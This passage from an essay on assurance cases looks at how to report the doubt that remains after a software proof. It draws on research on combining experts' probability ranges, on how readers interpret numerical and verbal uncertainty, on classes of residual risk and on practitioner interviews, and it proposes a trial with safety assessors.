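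He recruited 350 people in the United States through an online marketplace for small tasks. They answered 30 questions about future events, such as whether Egypt would release some detained journalists by a certain date. Each person gave a lower probability l, an upper probability u and a best guess b. Lyon then compared the plain average of the best guesses with an average in which each person's weight is

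w = 1 − (u − l)

Suppose one engineer gives a range of 0.01 to 0.04 with a best guess of 0.02, and another gives 0 to 0.60 with a best guess of 0.20. The plain average of the best guesses is 0.11. If each guess is weighted by one minus the width of its range, the weights are 0.97 and 0.40, and the weighted average is about 0.073.

Weighting reduced the Brier score by an average of 7.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.2% to 11.1%. Using the midpoint of each range instead of the best guess reduced it by only 4.8%. The participants therefore knew something about where in the range the truth was likely to lie that their endpoints didn't show. This is a fairly good reason to ask an engineer for a best guess as well as the two endpoints.

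Lyon's formula would help little with the small doubts that remain after a proof, because it would give narrow and wide ranges similar weights. A range of 0.01 to 0.03 has a weight of 0.98 and a range of 0 to 0.10 has a weight of 0.90, although the second is five times as wide. The result also concerns the accuracy of an average, not whether the individual ranges were wide enough.

### How readers interpret a range

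An engineer who gives a range for an estimate may lose little trust by doing so. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden, Freeman and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including a preregistered replication with a national sample and an experiment on the BBC News website. Participants read facts on topics such as migration, with or without a statement of how uncertain the figure was. Those who saw the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly, mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than as a numerical range.

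Readers' trust also depends on the subject and on the question they have to answer. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* describes an experiment in which people found a precise estimate more believable than a wider range that contained it, yet also chose the precise estimate when asked which statement they were more sceptical about. For weather forecasts and climate projections, where people expect variation, they trusted a range more than a single prediction. A proof seems to make precision possible, so a hospital manager may be surprised to get a range.

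Trust doesn't show that a reader has understood the range. Dieckmann, Peters and Gregory (2015), in *At Home on the Range?*, ran three studies of how people imagine the values inside a numerical range. Some people thought all the values were about equally likely, and others thought the middle ones were more likely. People were more likely to favour the middle if they were better with numbers or saw a best estimate beside the range. A reader who favours the middle would treat the hospital's range of 0.010 to 0.151 as about 0.08, which supports installing the viewer. So although a best guess helps to combine experts' opinions, showing it to readers can lead them to give the middle of the range too much weight.

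Other readers lean towards the worse end. In *Communication of ambiguous risk information*, Viscusi, Magat and Huber (1991) gave 646 people information about environmental risks. People judged a risk to be higher when the information was more ambiguous. The effect was modest for the typical person but large for a few. A manager and a regulator who read the same report may therefore use different probabilities if it gives only the two ends. A written decision rule, such as comparing the upper end with a threshold, makes this less likely.

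### The same phrase with different meanings

Interpretations of phrases vary more. In 1951 an American intelligence report said that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 in 100. Bloomfield and Rushby mention a more damaging case, the Bay of Pigs invasion of 1961, in which officials interpreted a "fair chance" of success differently.

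Giving each phrase an official meaning helps only partly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "very unlikely" as a probability of at most 10%. Budescu, Por, Broomell and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, tested how the public in 24 countries understood such phrases. People took them to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning and made them more consistent across languages.

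Misreading a verbal rating would matter for a doubt of a few per cent. The hospital installs the viewer only when the probability of a specification error is below 0.1. If an assessor calls such an error "very unlikely" and a manager takes that to mean 0.15, the manager would refuse a viewer that the assessor thought safe.

Numbers can also mislead. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that before the 1986 Challenger space shuttle disaster, engineers were seriously concerned about how the rocket's seals would behave in the cold, but managers relied on numerical risk estimates that didn't take this into account. An interval from the same calculation would have been no better if it had also left out the engineers' concerns.

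### Four classes of residual risk

A verbal rating can also tell people what to do. Bloomfield and Rushby classify each concern that remains at the end of an assurance case by combining how likely it is that the concern has been wrongly dismissed with its worst possible consequences:

- **Significant.** The concern is above the threshold by itself, so engineers must eliminate it or reduce its effects.
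- **Minor.** The concern is below the threshold, but many like it could exceed the threshold together.
- **Manageable.** This is a group of minor concerns whose number and total severity stay below the threshold.
- **Negligible.** Even many similar concerns stay below the threshold together.

A finished case can contain only negligible concerns and manageable minor ones. A minor concern might be a proof obligation (a condition that must hold for the proof to work) that the software can't decide, so a person has to check it. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that ten of these might be acceptable but 100 would not.

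For the hospital, crashes that the restart program fixes within a second are probably negligible. Mirrored scans are significant unless they are extremely unlikely. These classes separate harmless errors from dangerous ones and show whether anyone has to act, which an interval of 0.005 to 0.05 for specification error does not. They also prompt a reviewer to ask how many similar concerns there are, which is easy to overlook when each has its own small number.

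But the classes depend on a threshold that people usually set in words, so two reviewers could classify the same concern differently. With numbers, reviewers can find the point at which minor doubts are no longer manageable. If each human check has a probability of at most 0.0005 of missing a flaw, the doubts sum to at most 0.005 for ten checks and 0.05 for 100. With a limit of 0.01, the hospital could accept up to 20 such checks. A reviewer therefore learns more from a class and its interval together than from either alone.

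### What practitioners do now

In *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024) interviewed 19 people who had worked on assurance cases for real systems. The researchers invited 29 people from their professional networks, so the sample isn't random. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, in industries such as cars, defence, aviation, rail and nuclear power.

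All 19 had used review by colleagues or independent experts. Twelve had used defeaters, which are explicit reasons why a claim might be false, and nine had used checklists. Only two had used a quantitative method on a real system, though another 13 knew about such methods. Thirteen had a negative opinion of them and one had a positive one.

Their objections apply to intervals to different degrees. One participant worried about telling a regulator that a system was safe "with 86% confidence" and then having to prove the figure. A range is easier to defend than an exact number, but the regulator could still ask where its ends came from. Others said that nobody knows whether the methods work, which is also Graydon and Holloway's main complaint. Others asked whether 0.82 is high enough to deploy a system, and a range of 0.75 to 0.90 raises the same question unless somebody has set a threshold.

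Intervals add to the extra work that thirteen participants named as a barrier. A recent method based on Dempster–Shafer theory needs four numbers for each item at the bottom of the argument and three for each item above. Diemert and colleagues mention an industrial case with about 500 items, which would need at least 1,500 numbers with this method. Replacing each number with a range would double that. Giving one range each for the proof tool, the specification and the model would take much less work.

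The one favourable participant found that experts could react to a starting estimate more easily than they could invent one, which fits the evidence that people judge ranges better than they produce them. The same participant said that the first time a team at their company used defeaters, it found about 25 problems that earlier safety cases had missed, about 12 of which were hard to fix. No interviewee described a number revealing faults in this way, but only two had used quantitative methods, so the interviews provide little evidence about what those methods could do.

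Only six of the 19 had used the results of a confidence assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 had used them to communicate with managers, customers and others. How people interpret the results may therefore matter as much as how engineers calculate them.

### A trial with safety assessors

The experiments on reading ranges involved members of the public. Diemert and colleagues asked assessors what they do, but didn't test how they respond to different reports. A trial could give experienced assessors assurance cases with the same evidence and argument, and randomly vary whether the remaining doubt is reported as a single number, an interval, a phrase, or one of Bloomfield and Rushby's classes.

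Some of the cases should contain a planted error, such as a specification that does not distinguish left from right. Researchers could then measure how often assessors accept a faulty system or reject a sound one, how far they agree with each other, and which evidence they ask for next. The last measure would show whether an interval directs assessors' attention to the doubt that matters most. Another version of the study could add the reasons for each endpoint, to show whether the width itself helps or only the explanation.

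Such a trial would need many assessors. If 50% of them noticed the error with one format and 70% with another, researchers would need about 90 people for each format to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Four formats would take about 360 people, but Diemert and colleagues recruited 19. The trial would need fewer people if each assessor judged several cases in different formats and never saw the same case twice.
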